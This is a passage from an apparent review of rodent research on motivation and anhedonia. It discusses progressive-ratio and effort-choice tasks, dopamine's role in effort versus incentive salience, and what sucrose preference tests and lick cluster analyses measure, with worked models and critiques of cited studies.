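Poor learning is less of a problem if researchers train the animals before treating them. *Endotoxemia‐Induced Inflammation in the Absence of Obesity Is Associated With Decreased Anxiety‐Like and Impulsive Behavior* (2025) did this, then gave the rats occasional practice during the five weeks before the test. *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control* (2026) kept testing mice until their breakpoints had stayed within one step for three days. Animals can still forget early training, but one that presses briskly when each press earns a pellet has not forgotten what the lever does.

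### When the reward tastes worse

Even if all these controls are normal, a low breakpoint could still begin with a loss of 'liking'. If a food becomes less pleasant, an animal that has tried it will usually be less willing to work for it, even when its 'wanting' system works normally.

Kissileff and Herzog (2018), in *Progressive ratio (PR) schedules and the sipometer*, review experiments by Anthony Sclafani and Karen Ackroff that tested this with sucrose. Sclafani and Ackroff used licks as the response and wanted to separate the taste of sucrose from its effects after swallowing. The animals licked more for more concentrated sucrose, and lever pressing gave the same result. The mice in the hold-down task also earned more rewards for stronger sucrose, at concentrations from 5% to 40%.

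A fall in breakpoint from 118 to 32 therefore cannot show which component has changed. The rat may like sugar as much as before but want it less, or it may want sugar less because it likes it less. Scoring the rat's taste reactions to the same reward would help, because normal reactions would make the second explanation much less likely.

A high breakpoint also does not show that an animal strongly 'likes' what it is working for. Rats with subthalamic lesions made fewer hedonic reactions to sucrose, but other rats with such lesions worked at least as hard as controls for food. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, 29 rats worked for cocaine on some days and for water sweetened with saccharin on others, and their breakpoint for cocaine was twice as high. When the same rats could choose between the two, they preferred the sweetened water. Cocaine is a stimulant, so it may have increased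 pressing directly.

### Separating effort from delay

Higher ratios require more work and more time. At one press per second, the sixteenth pellet takes nearly two minutes to earn. A rat that gives up there may be avoiding the effort or unwilling to wait.

In *A Progressive Ratio Task with Costly Resets Reveals Adaptive Effort-Delay Trade-Offs*, Rivera, Guerrero Leon and colleagues (2025) let 24 rats reduce the effort needed for food by accepting a delay. Each pellet required one more press than the last, but in some sessions the rat could press a second lever to reset the requirement to one press. Both levers then retracted for 10 or 60 seconds, depending on the session. In standard sessions the second lever did nothing. Each session lasted 45 minutes, and no signal indicated which kind it was, so the rats had to try the second lever to find out. Rivera and colleagues excluded one rat that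 hardly ever used the second lever.

The best strategy depends on the delay. Suppose a rat makes *p* presses a second, needs *h* seconds to collect and eat each pellet, and waits *D* seconds after a reset. If it resets after every *n* pellets, its rate of earning is

*R* = *n* / (*D* + *nh* + *n*(*n* + 1)/2*p*)

The last term is the time spent pressing, because the requirements from 1 to *n* add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2. The rate is highest when *n* is close to √(2*pD*). At two presses a second, the rat should therefore reset after about 6 pellets if the delay is 10 seconds and after about 15 if it is 60 seconds. (Rivera and colleagues give these same figures for one press a second, but at that speed their equation gives 4 or 5 pellets and 11.)

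The rats adjusted in the right direction:

| Session | Pellets before a reset | Pellets earned per session |
|---|---|---|
| 10-second delay | About 7 | 328 |
| 60-second delay | About 12 | 210 |
| Standard, no reset | Not applicable (breakpoint about 67) | 67 |

Their choices followed the calculated optimum closely across sessions (*r* = 0.81), but in 85 of 87 sessions they worked longer than the optimum before resetting. Foraging animals often make a similar mistake by staying too long at a food source that is running out.

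Rivera and colleagues argue that the task can separate two kinds of reluctance. A rat that mainly dislikes effort should reset early and accept the delays, while a rat that mainly dislikes delay should postpone resetting and climb to higher ratios. This makes sense, and the response to the longer delay supports part of it. But they varied only the delay, in healthy rats. They did not test whether making the lever harder to press, or giving a drug that makes effort more aversive, would change the rats' behaviour as predicted.

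Rats that worked longer between resets also reached higher breakpoints in standard sessions (*r* = 0.74 for the short delay and 0.77 for the long one). Rivera and colleagues take this as evidence that both tasks measure a similar sensitivity to cost, but pressing speed may explain some of the correlation. Completing 67 ratios takes 2,278 presses, or about five presses every six seconds for all 45 minutes. Many rats were probably still working when the session ended, so their "breakpoints" may partly reflect how fast they could press. Fast rats would get further before time ran out and, according to the equation, should also work longer between resets.

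### A model of incentive and movement

A rat's pressing throughout the session provides more information than its stopping point alone. Peter Killeen developed a general theory of how rewards drive behaviour, and Bradshaw and Killeen later used it to build a model of progressive-ratio performance. Bezzina and colleagues fitted the data from their lesioned rats with a simpler equation from an earlier version, which did not account for the pause that animals take after each reward.

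As Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues set it out, the newer model predicts both the pause and the speed of pressing from *T*, the total time the animal took over the previous ratio:

pause = *T*₀ + *kT*

running rate = 1 / [*δ*(1 + *T*/*a*)]

*T*₀ is the shortest pause, and *k* sets how much the pause grows as rewards become less frequent. As before, *δ* is the minimum time per press and *a* is how long one reward keeps the animal active. The overall rate is the number of presses in a ratio divided by its total time, including the pause. The running rate leaves out the pause. Researchers fit the model to both rates together to estimate all four quantities for each rat.

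The model can separate movement from incentive because they affect different parts of the session. Suppose a healthy rat has a *δ* of 0.2 seconds and an *a* of 25 seconds, which are close to the averages Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues found for rats working for sucrose. The equation then gives these running rates:

| Rat | Presses per second after a 5-second ratio | Presses per second after a 75-second ratio |
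|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 4.2 | 1.25 |
| Slow movement (*δ* doubled) | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| Weak incentive (*a* halved) | 3.6 | 0.71 |

Early in the session, the rat with weak incentive presses nearly as fast as the healthy one, while the slow rat presses at half speed. The breakpoint comes from late in the session, when the two impaired rats look almost the same and are hardest to tell apart.

Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues tested the model with 12 rats working for sucrose and 12 working for corn oil. When they let the rats eat freely between sessions, *a* fell and *δ* did not change significantly, as expected if *a* measures incentive and *δ* measures movement. The model also revealed a difference between the two foods that the breakpoint did not show. In sessions after a drug-free injection, *a* averaged 23 seconds for sucrose and 70 for corn oil, but the average breakpoints were 163 and 174.

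The separation may be less clean than this suggests. The minimum time for a press should not depend on the reward, yet *δ* averaged 0.21 seconds in the sucrose group and 0.44 in the corn oil group after those injections. In the main comparison of the two groups, the difference in *δ* fell just short of statistical significance. Rats may also press in bursts with short gaps between presses, and the model would treat those gaps as slow movement. The estimates of pausing are harder to interpret, because the paper reports in its results that hunger lengthened the shortest pause but states the opposite in its discussion. The model also has no separate term for how much the animal dislikes the work, so a growing dislike of pressing could appear as a lower *a*, a higher *δ* or both.

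Even a perfect estimate of *a* would not separate 'wanting' from 'liking'. Olarte-Sánchez and colleagues also gave their rats THC, the main active ingredient of cannabis. At the two higher doses, *a* for sucrose rose from 23 to about 30 seconds, while the breakpoint did not change significantly. THC did not raise *a* for corn oil, or for food pellets in an earlier experiment they reanalysed. They suggest the drug may have acted on the taste buds and made the sucrose taste sweeter. If so, *a* rose because the reward tasted better, and a fall in *a* could equally mean it tasted worse.

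## Effort-choice tasks

A rat on a progressive-ratio schedule must either work or go without food. In an effort-choice task, it can work for a better food or take a poorer one that requires little effort. This helps to separate two reasons for working less. A rat that has lost its appetite should eat less of both foods, while a rat that is only less willing to work should switch to the poorer food and keep eating.

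### The lever or the chow

In 1991, John Salamone and colleagues introduced a task in which a hungry rat can press a lever five times for a small, carbohydrate-rich pellet or eat ordinary laboratory chow without pressing. Healthy rats prefer the pellets, getting most of their food by pressing and eating only a little chow.

Salamone and Correa (2024), in *The Neurobiology of Activational Aspects of Motivation*, review later findings from this task and its variants. After a low dose of haloperidol or another dopamine blocker, rats press much less and eat much more chow. Blocking dopamine only in the accumbens, or destroying it there with 6-OHDA, has the same effect, but removing it from the neostriatum does not. When both foods are free, the treatments that cause this shift do not change how much the animals eat or which food they prefer. The rats apparently still prefer the pellets but are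 less willing to press for them.

Rats also press less if they are fed before the session or given the appetite suppressant fenfluramine or drugs that block cannabinoid receptors, but they eat less chow as well. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* (2018) adds amphetamine to this group, because doses that reduced pressing did not increase chow eating. Amphetamine raises dopamine, so a fall in pressing does not show whether dopamine has risen or fallen, and the amount of chow eaten is more informative.

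Tetrabenazine, a drug that depletes dopamine by stopping neurons from storing it, also shifts rats from pressing the lever to eating the chow. In a detailed record described by Salamone and Correa, the drugged rats pressed only slightly more slowly within each run of five presses, but they took many more long pauses and ate chow during them. The total time they spent on the two foods did not change. A generally sluggish or uninterested rat would probably have spent less time on food in total.

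In another version, rats could press a lever seven times for strong sucrose or drink a weaker solution without pressing. Tetrabenazine again shifted them to the weaker solution. The same doses did not change which solution they preferred when neither required pressing, and did not reduce their hedonic taste reactions to sucrose. This is a particularly clear case of motivational anhedonia without consummatory anhedonia, because the researchers tested effort and taste reactions with the same drug and the same kind of reward.

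Researchers can also put the lever on a progressive-ratio schedule and leave chow in the chamber. Rats start by pressing and switch to chow when the next reward takes too many presses. *Dopamine, Effort-Based Choice, and Behavioral Economics* reports that eight healthy rats pressed much less once chow was available, so a breakpoint depends partly on what other food is available. *Willingness to work for sucrose* reports that rats differ strongly and consistently in how long they keep pressing in this task, so a small group could easily contain mostly rats that persist or mostly rats that stop early. Dopamine blockers made rats stop pressing sooner without reducing how much chow they ate, while feeding rats beforehand reduced both pressing and chow intake.

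One weakness of the original task is that its two options differ in more than effort. Pellets and chow are different foods, and pressing a lever has to be learned, while eating chow from the floor hardly does. A maze can offer the same food on both sides.

### A barrier in the maze

In *Anhedonia or Anergia* ("anergia" means a lack of energy), Salamone and colleagues (1994) trained rats in a T-shaped maze with four pellets at the end of one arm and two at the end of the other. For some rats, a barrier 44 centimetres high blocked the way to the four pellets. Haloperidol made these rats choose the four-pellet arm less often, but it did not affect the choices of rats trained without the barrier. Depleting dopamine in the accumbens had the same effects. The rats could evidently still tell the arms apart and still preferred four pellets to two.

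Cousins and colleagues (1996), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine depletions alter relative response allocation*, tested whether rats with dopamine lesions could still climb. They left the open arm empty for one group, so that climbing was the only way to get food. The lesioned rats in this group climbed only slightly less than before, and they had recovered by the second week. When the open arm held two pellets, lesioned rats climbed much less throughout the three weeks of testing. They were therefore able to climb, but did so less often when there was another way to eat.

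Other versions of the maze gave similar results. In *The VMAT-2 inhibitor tetrabenazine alters effort-related decision making* (2015), tetrabenazine reduced climbing when the other arm held two pellets, but had no effect when that arm was empty or when there was no barrier. The antidepressant bupropion, which slows the removal of dopamine, reversed the reduction. In mice, haloperidol made no difference when both arms had a barrier. In another laboratory, Mai, Sommer and Hauber (2011) found that rats with dopamine lesions in the accumbens core chose the effortful option less than controls did, whether they were hungry or full, which makes it hard to attribute the difference to a loss of appetite.

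### Why the number of presses matters

Rats with little dopamine in the accumbens press a lever almost normally when each press earns a pellet, but they do much worse when a pellet takes many presses. Salamone and colleagues (2001), in *Nucleus accumbens dopamine depletions make animals highly sensitive to high fixed ratio requirements*, trained rats on six fixed requirements, from 5 presses to 300. Before surgery, the rats kept up high rates of pressing even at 300. Depleting their accumbens dopamine had a small, brief effect at 5 presses and partly reduced the rate of pressing at 20 and 50. At 200 and 300, the depleted rats were severely impaired, and on the last day of testing at 300 none of them earned any food.

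The rats earned one pellet for 50 presses, two for 100, four for 200 and six for 300, so each pellet always took 50 presses. The lesioned rats still did much worse on the long runs. Their difficulty therefore cannot depend only on the work required per pellet, and the long stretch of pressing before any food arrived must also have mattered.

Feeding rats beforehand affects their pressing differently from dopamine loss. Salamone and Correa cite an experiment that compared the two when each pellet took 1, 4, 16 or 64 presses. Rats that had already eaten pressed less than rats with dopamine loss when one press was enough, but were less affected at 64. Lack of appetite made food less worth having even when it took little work to get, while dopamine loss mattered mainly when food took a lot of work.

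Higher ratios also take longer to complete, so the lesioned rats might have been unwilling to wait. Mingote, Weber and colleagues (2005), in *Ratio and time requirements on operant schedules*, tested this by varying the wait and the work separately. Each pellet became available after an unpredictable interval that averaged 60 or 120 seconds. Some rats then needed one press to get it, and others needed ten. The lesions removed more than 90% of the dopamine in the accumbens. In the first week after surgery, the rats earned these numbers of pellets in a half-hour session:

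| Average wait | Presses needed after the wait | Controls | Lesioned rats | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1 | 28.3 | 27.3 | 4% fewer |
| 60 seconds | 10 | 25.1 | 21.4 | 15% fewer |
| 120 seconds | 1 | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4% fewer |
| 120 seconds | 10 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 17% fewer |

Doubling the wait barely changed the effect of the lesion, but requiring nine more presses made the effect about four times as large. Healthy rats responded to the ten-press requirement by pressing faster. Lesioned rats sped up much less, and a loss of presses less than a second apart accounted for 85% to 91% of the drop in their pressing.

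On other schedules, lesioned rats that needed five presses per pellet got a pellet about every eight seconds and still pressed more slowly than controls. Those that needed one press but waited a minute for each pellet pressed at nearly the normal rate. This also suggests that waiting was not the main problem, because the rats that waited longer were less impaired.

Mingote and colleagues' experiment makes delay an unlikely explanation for most of the effect, but waiting may still contribute. The lesioned rats took more pauses of over 20 seconds on all four schedules, including those that required only one press. Other experiments found that similar lesions disrupted pressing when the wait was always the same length. The effect of the ten-press requirement also lasted only for the first week, after which the lesioned rats' pressing no longer differed significantly from the controls'.

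It is also unclear whether "effort" is the right word for what the lesioned rats avoid. Salamone and Correa say it is not clear that the force needed for each press has much influence on how badly dopamine loss affects a rat, though most people would expect a stiffer lever to be as tiring as extra presses. They add that force, time and the number of presses could interact. The rats may have less difficulty with muscular work than with continuing a long series of actions before food appears.

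### A small model of the choice

A simple model shows what an effort-choice task can and cannot separate. Suppose that each option has a value

*V* = *aR* − *kE*

where *R* is the size of the reward and *E* is the effort it takes. The number *a* is how strongly reward counts in the animal's choices, and *k* is how strongly effort counts against an option. (Both letters had other meanings in the model of progressive-ratio performance.) The chance that the animal chooses the hard option is

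*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*d*))

where *d* is the value of the hard option minus the value of the easy one. If the two values are equal, *P* is 50%.

Suppose the hard option has a reward of 4 and an effort of 5, and the easy option has a reward of 1 and no effort. For a healthy rat with an *a* of 1 and a *k* of 0.4, the hard option is worth 4 − 2 = 2 and the easy one is worth 1. With a difference of 1, the rat chooses the hard option 73% of the time.

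If reward counts half as much (*a* = 0.5), the hard option is worth 2 − 2 = 0 and the easy one 0.5, so the difference is −0.5 and the rat chooses the hard option 38% of the time. If *a* stays at 1 but *k* rises to 0.7, the hard option is worth 4 − 3.5 = 0.5 and the easy one 1. The difference is again −0.5, so the rat chooses the hard option equally often. A researcher could not distinguish the two rats from any number of trials with these two options.

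Removing the effort separates them, because *k* then has nothing to multiply:

| Rat | *a* | *k* | Larger reward chosen, with effort | Larger reward chosen, effort removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 0.4 | 73% | 95% |
| Less sensitive to reward | 0.5 | 0.4 | 38% | 82% |
| More sensitive to effort | 1 | 0.7 | 38% | 95% |
| More random in its choices | 0.5 | 0.2 | 62% | 82% |

The last rat has half the normal value of both *a* and *k*, which makes its choices more random. In the test without effort, it chooses exactly like the rat that is less sensitive to reward. In the test with effort, it still chooses the hard option more than half the time, because randomness can weaken a preference but not reverse it. A researcher therefore needs both tests to distinguish the rats.

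Dopamine loss did not change the rats' choices in the maze without a barrier, where the larger reward took no extra effort. This suggests that dopamine loss acts more like a rise in *k* than a fall in *a*. But the test is poor at detecting a fall in *a* if healthy rats almost always choose the larger reward. With an *a* of 2, the model rat would choose it 99.8% of the time, and halving *a* would lower this only to 95%, which a small experiment could easily miss. Offering three pellets against two would make the choice closer and the test more sensitive.

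The model is also too simple to explain some of the data. It treats 300 presses for six pellets as worth six times as much as 50 presses for one, so a rat that finds the short run worthwhile should find the long one even more so, but the lesioned rats did the opposite. To explain this, the penalty for effort would have to rise faster than the number of presses, or the model would need a separate penalty for going a long time without food. The model also has no option of doing nothing, which a rat that has already eaten may well prefer to either food.

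The number *a* measures only how much the size of a reward influences choice, so it is not a measure of 'liking'. It could fall because the rat 'likes' the food less, 'wants' it less, or has forgotten which arm holds more. A normal *a* doesn't show that 'liking' is normal either, because a rat might find pellets much less pleasant than it used to and still reliably go to the arm with four of them. Taste reactions are better evidence of 'liking'.

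### Shifts without dopamine, and dopamine changes without shifts

Factors other than dopamine can also change the outcome of these tasks. In *A Common Stay-on-Goal Mechanism in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, González, Malvaez and colleagues (2025) used light to silence neurons in the anterior cingulate, a region at the front of the brain. The silencing began when each pellet arrived and lasted two seconds or until the rat collected it. On a progressive-ratio schedule, the rats pressed less and had lower breakpoints. They collected their pellets as quickly as usual, so González and colleagues conclude that the pellets' motivational value had not changed and that the region helps rats persist.

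Collection time is weak evidence for that conclusion, which may still be right. A hungry rat will probably hurry to a sugar pellet it has already earned even if it values the pellet much less. The light also came on just as the reward arrived, so it could have affected how the rat responded to the reward itself. Testing the rats' taste reactions with the same neurons silenced would help check this.

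In *Sex-Dependent Effects of Glutamatergic Disruption on Dopaminergic Neuron Subtype*, researchers disrupted one kind of excitatory input to a type of dopamine neuron that is vulnerable in Parkinson's disease. The mice could press five or ten times for chocolate pellets or eat free chow. Like the controls, they worked for the chocolate and ate very little chow. This suggests that not every disturbance of dopamine neurons reduces willingness to work. However, the neurons could still release dopamine, and ten presses may have taken too little effort to reveal a small change.

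Drug companies are interested in these tasks because they could help find treatments for low motivation. In *Effort, timing and choice* (June 2026), Almeida-Correa, Wesemann and colleagues, most of whom work for the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, presented a refined version for rodents that is highly sensitive to drugs acting on dopamine. Such a task could be very useful for comparing drugs, but the cingulate experiment shows that an animal that scores badly on it does not necessarily have a dopamine problem.

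### Activation or incentive salience?

Researchers who agree that dopamine loss leaves pleasure intact still disagree about what it impairs. Salamone and Correa distinguish the direction of motivated behaviour (what an animal approaches or avoids) from its activation (how vigorously and persistently the animal acts). They think dopamine in the accumbens is especially important for activation. An animal without this dopamine still seeks food but chooses an easier way to get it. They leave open whether the work seems harder to the animal or the animal senses that it has less energy. *Neurochemical drivers of effort*, another review, also concludes that dopamine mainly mobilises effort.

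According to Berridge and Robinson's incentive-salience account, a rat with little dopamine stops pressing the lever because the lever and the pellets no longer attract it strongly. It may still eat the chow because even a weak attraction is enough when the food is within reach.

The two accounts overlap a good deal. Salamone and Correa accept that cues for food can invigorate an animal's actions, and they cite Berridge's work on taste reactions as evidence for their view. Berridge accepts that dopamine has a general activating role, but thinks this role is too broad to explain why an animal pursues one reward and not another. Robbins and Everitt (2007) defended the activation account in a reply to Berridge, *A role for mesencephalic dopamine in activation*. Much of the disagreement is about which description is more basic.

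Several results fit the activation account better. If dopamine loss simply made food less attractive, rats should prefer four pellets to two less strongly even without a barrier, though the test may have been too easy to show this. In Bailey and colleagues' experiment, haloperidol also changed mice's choices even though both levers earned the same milk. In another experiment, described by Salamone and Correa, mice could eat sucrose or run in a wheel, which they find highly rewarding. Tetrabenazine made them run less and eat more, whereas a general loss of 'wanting' should have reduced both.

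A simple version of the incentive-salience account also has difficulty explaining why rats still seek and eat food after losing dopamine in the accumbens. Mingote and colleagues' rats still worked for food, although on average they had lost more accumbens dopamine than the rats that starved in Berridge and Robinson's lesion study. Rats with similar lesions in the lever-or-chow task even ate more chow than usual. Dopamine in the accumbens therefore cannot be the only source of 'wanting' for food. The starving rats had also lost most of the dopamine in the neostriatum, which may be why they stopped eating. Berridge and Robinson could reply that dopamine in both structures supports 'wanting', but that makes it harder to distinguish a loss of 'wanting' from the difficulty starting movements that neostriatal damage can cause.

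The incentive-salience account fits the results from long ratios better. A rat that has to press 300 times has only the lever and the surrounding cues to keep it going, so its pressing should drop most if those cues become less motivating. This would also explain why the number of presses seems to matter more than the force of each one. But Salamone and Correa also say that cues help sustain long runs of work, so this result does not distinguish between the two accounts.

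Recordings from dopamine neurons are also inconclusive. *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement* cites a study of monkeys reaching for rewards in which only 13% of the recorded activity followed the reward minus the effort. Most dopamine neurons therefore may not signal how much work lies ahead, although dopamine could still help an animal do the work. *Cocaine self-administration attenuates brain glucose metabolism and functional connectivity in rats* mentions recent evidence that the dopamine released at a reward reflects both the reward's size and the effort already made. In people, Westbrook, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) found in *Striatal dopamine can enhance both fast working memory, and slow reinforcement learning* that dopamine can reduce sensitivity to effort, which would correspond to a lower *k*. That supports a role for dopamine in effort, but a stronger pull from the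 reward could also make the effort seem less important.

An experiment that varied cues and effort separately would better distinguish whether dopamine mainly provides incentive salience or supports activation. In one test, a rat could choose between two levers that each delivered the same pellet after one press, with one lever beside a light that had long signalled food. If dopamine mainly provides incentive salience, a lesion that depletes it should greatly reduce the rat's preference for the lever by the light, even though both levers take little effort. In a second test, the levers would have the same cues and deliver the same pellet, but one would require twenty presses. If dopamine mainly supports activation, the lesion should have its largest effect in this second test.

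In the second test, food would follow the first press sooner on the easy lever, so that lever might become the more attractive cue as well as the one that takes less effort. The experimenter would have to delay the easy lever's pellet until it arrived as late as the hard lever's. If the lesion still moved rats to the easy lever, that would greatly strengthen the case for the activation account. If it affected only the preference for the light, it would instead strengthen the incentive-salience account to a similar degree. The lesion could well affect both the choice of lever and the preference for the light.

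## What sucrose preference and licking patterns measure

Researchers who study depression in rodents usually test for anhedonia by giving an animal two bottles, one of plain water and one of 1% or 2% sucrose solution. Healthy rats and mice drink mostly from the sweet bottle. If an animal drinks about equally from both after weeks of stress, researchers often conclude that it has lost its pleasure in sugar. The test is cheap and gives a single number, the percentage of the total liquid drunk that came from the sweet bottle.

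*Chronic mild stress paradigm as a rat model of depression* argues that the sucrose preference test measures sensitivity to pleasure, not reward-seeking, and does not depend on learning, anxiety or movement. That would make it a test of 'liking'. But the animal still has to find the sweet bottle, choose it over the other one and keep drinking. In 2023, two laboratories that had recorded every lick reported that all these steps affect the result.

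### Choosing, drinking and remembering

In *A computational analysis of mouse behavior in the sucrose preference test*, Verharen, de Jong and colleagues (2023) gave 25 mice a sucrose bottle and a water bottle for 12 hours. The researchers counted licks as part of the same visit until the mouse paused for five seconds. On average, 90.5% of the licks were for sucrose. The mice visited the sucrose bottle more often than the water bottle and licked more times per visit.

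Either habit can produce a preference. Let *q* be the share of visits that go to the sucrose bottle, and let *r* be the average number of licks in a sucrose visit divided by the average number in a water visit. The preference is then

*P* = *qr* / (*qr* + 1 − *q*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a healthy mouse makes 70% of its visits to the sucrose bottle and licks three times as much per visit there as at the water bottle. Its sucrose preference, measured as the share of its licks that are at the sucrose bottle, is 88%. A second mouse also licks three times as much per visit at the sucrose but visits both bottles equally often, so its preference is 75%. A third mouse still makes 70% of its visits to the sucrose but licks only 1.3 times as much per visit there, and its preference is also 75%. The second and third mice get the same score, although the second seems less drawn to the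 sucrose and the third seems to enjoy it less.

A mouse also has to learn which bottle is sweet. Verharen and colleagues fitted a model in which each visit moves the mouse's estimate of a bottle's value towards what the bottle delivered, by a fraction called the learning rate. A "hedonia parameter" gives the value of sucrose relative to water. In simulations based on the 25 mice, differences in the hedonia parameter explained 8.3% of the variation in how often mice chose sucrose during a two-hour test and 38.7% during a 12-hour test. Learning mattered more than hedonia in short tests, so a slow learner could easily look anhedonic.

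The researchers also deliberately produced a false case of anhedonia. They used light to silence neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, in five mice during a one-hour test. Silencing the neurons for the first 20 minutes lowered the mice's preference for sucrose, but doing so for the middle 20 minutes did not. A loss of pleasure should have lowered it both times. Apparently, the early silencing kept the mice from learning where the sucrose was, while the later silencing had no effect because they had already learned this.

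Many laboratories swap the bottles partway through the test. In the simulations, swapping made learning so important that the hedonia parameter never explained more than 9.9% of the variation, so Verharen and colleagues recommend long sessions without a swap. However, Wulff, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *How Sucrose Preference Is Gained and Lost*, found that mice preferred one of two bottles even when both contained water. Without a swap, a mouse may therefore seem to prefer sucrose just because the sucrose bottle is on its favourite side. Assigning the sides at random would protect the average of a large group from this bias, but not individual scores.

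"Hedonia parameter" is also too strong a name. The parameter measures how much more a mouse values sucrose than water when choosing between them, and this could fall because the mouse 'wants' sucrose less. It rose when the researchers added bitter quinine to the water, although the sucrose was the same, and it fell when the mice had food in the chamber. The model can still detect changes that cancel out in sucrose preference. After four hours of restraint, male mice had a higher hedonia parameter but a lower learning rate, and their preference for sucrose did not change.

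Sucrose preference also depends on factors that have little to do with either 'liking' or 'wanting'. It can partly reflect what sugar does after the animal swallows it. Berrio, Hestehave and Kalliokoski (2024), in *Reliability of sucrose preference testing*, warn that hunger and thirst affect the result when animals go without food and water for long periods before the test. Stress may also dull the sense of taste. *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* describes mice that responded less to sweet tastes after ten days of attacks by other mice. A mouse that can barely taste 1% sucrose has little reason to prefer it. Dulled taste also affects taste reactivity tests. Repeating the test with stronger sucrose would help to detect the problem.

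### Counting licks in a row

A drinking mouse licks about eight to ten times a second, in a rhythm that probably comes from circuits in the hindbrain. Wulff and colleagues found that mice licked no faster for sucrose than for water, but they licked for longer before pausing. Licking microstructure is the pattern of these pauses and the runs of licks between them, which researchers call clusters. Cluster size is the average number of licks in a cluster. Two rats that each make 600 licks may drink the same amount, but one that licks in 20 clusters has a cluster size of 30, and one that licks in 60 clusters has a cluster size of 10.

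In *Wistar Kyoto Rats Display Anhedonia In Consumption but Retain Some Sensitivity*, Wright, Gilmour and Dwyer (2020) argue that lick cluster size measures hedonic reactions. Clusters get longer as sucrose gets stronger and shorter as quinine gets stronger. Drugs that change how pleasant people find food also change cluster size in rodents. *Handling method alters the hedonic value of reward in laboratory mice* adds that clusters shrink when an animal has learned to associate a flavour with illness.

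Cluster size can also change independently of how much the animal drinks. According to *Contexts Control Negative Contrast and Restrict the Expression of Flavor Preference Conditioning*, mice lick most in total at medium sucrose concentrations, but their clusters keep growing as the concentration rises. Strong sucrose fills them up, so they stop sooner even though they lick more eagerly while drinking. Some researchers therefore use one recording to measure both components, much as Zhu and colleagues did with bouts of drinking. *Predictive and motivational factors influencing anticipatory contrast* treats the number of licks per cluster as a measure of 'liking' and the number of clusters as one of 'wanting', but notes that the number of clusters also reflects the effects of food already swallowed.

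This method is much more practical than taste reactivity because the animal needs no cannula, a computer counts the licks, and researchers can test the same animal daily for weeks.

Cluster size is still open to Berridge's objection that licking at a spout is voluntary and so depends partly on motivation. Castro and colleagues point out that dopamine blockers and 6-OHDA lesions shorten rats' bursts of licking but leave taste reactions unchanged. If taste reactions measure 'liking', dopamine can change the length of a burst without changing 'liking'.

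Losing dopamine may also make it physically harder to keep licking, which would be another reason not to read short clusters as a loss of 'liking'. Normal clusters are easier to interpret. If an animal starts fewer clusters but licks as many times as before in each one, it probably still 'likes' the drink.

Laboratories also disagree about how long a pause has to be to end a run of licks. Wright and colleagues used half a second and Wulff and colleagues used one second. Verharen and colleagues used five seconds, and got the same results with limits from half a second to ten seconds. However, *Licking microstructure behavior classifies a spectrum of emotional states in mice* suggests that differences in this limit partly explain why studies of sweet tastes conflict. In that study's experiments, mice made about as many licks and bursts for saccharin as for water.

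### Wistar Kyoto rats

Breeders produced Wistar Kyoto rats to compare with a strain that has high blood pressure. Researchers later noticed that the rats easily developed ulcers under stress and that some common antidepressants had little effect on them, so they began to use the strain as a model of depression. Studies of whether these rats drink less sugar water than other rats had given conflicting results.

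Wright and colleagues compared 24 male Wistar Kyoto rats with 24 ordinary male Wistar rats. Each day for 32 days, each rat had 3 minutes with 4% sucrose and then 6 minutes with a second bottle. The second bottle contained 4% sucrose on half of the days and 32% on the other half. The lighting and floor of the chamber indicated which concentration would come second. Healthy rats drink less of the first solution when they expect a much better one to follow, an effect called anticipatory contrast.

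In the amount they drank, the Wistar Kyoto rats showed this effect as clearly as the others, so they had evidently learned to predict what was coming from the lighting and floor. But their lick clusters were much smaller overall (p < 0.001), and expecting the better solution shortened them less than it did in ordinary rats (p = 0.041).

The same rats then had one bottle of 2%, 8% or 24% sucrose for ten minutes a day. Both strains drank most at 8%, but their clusters were largest at 24%. The Wistar Kyoto rats again had much smaller clusters than the other strain (p < 0.001), and their cluster size increased less with concentration (p < 0.001). They also drank less, but this difference disappeared or shrank greatly when the researchers allowed for their lower body weight. Cluster size was not related to body weight.

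Wright and colleagues conclude that the strain has consummatory anhedonia, and that its reaction to sweetness is blunted but not absent. The results fit this well, especially the weaker response to stronger sucrose. But Berridge's objection applies, because rats that were less motivated to keep drinking would also have made short clusters. Wistar Kyoto rats also floated motionless for much longer than ordinary rats in brief swim tests, so they may simply be quicker to stop whatever they are doing. Infusing sucrose into their mouths and scoring their reactions would be a good way to check.

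The preserved anticipation, drinking less 4% sucrose when 32% is coming, shows that the rats expect something better but not how hard they would work to get it. The smaller effect of expectation on cluster size is also ambiguous, because the rats' clusters were already so short that they had little room to shrink.

### What falls under chronic stress

Half of the rats of each strain in that study also experienced mild stress. They lived alone in bare cages, and three times a week they had wet bedding, a night with the lights on, a short swim or an encounter with an unfamiliar rat or its cage. These rats drank less sucrose, but their clusters of licks did not shrink. A researcher who measured only intake might have called them anhedonic, although they showed no sign of 'liking' sucrose less.

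Wulff and colleagues used harsher stress and found something similar. They restrained mice in tubes for four hours a day over two to three weeks, while exposing them to loud noise, flashing lights and the smell of fox urine. Afterwards, eight of the 16 males had a sucrose preference below 70%. These eight started fewer bouts of drinking at the sucrose bottle and more at the water bottle. Their bouts did not get shorter, and were still longer for sucrose than for water. Wulff and colleagues conclude that stress reduced reward-seeking but left palatability intact.

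Forgetting could explain part of this. Before the stress, the eight mice that lost their preference usually went back to the sucrose bottle after a pause of more than five minutes, but afterwards they returned to the two bottles about equally often. Mice that kept their preference also became worse at returning to the sucrose, but they often corrected themselves by switching from water to sucrose within a minute. The eight mice had not done this reliably even before the stress. They may have 'wanted' sucrose less, or they may have been less likely to correct a mistake in the first place.

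Verharen and colleagues reached a different conclusion about male mice. After four weeks of milder stress, males chose sucrose less often, their sucrose visits became shorter relative to their water visits, and their hedonia parameter fell. Females also lost some of their preference for sucrose, but none of their model parameters changed. They licked less in total, so they may not have sampled the bottles enough to learn the difference between them. The two studies differed in the type of stress, whether food was available and how they defined a bout, and neither scored taste reactions. The male results are some evidence of lower 'liking' after chronic stress, but they conflict with the other study and do not rule out lower 'wanting'.

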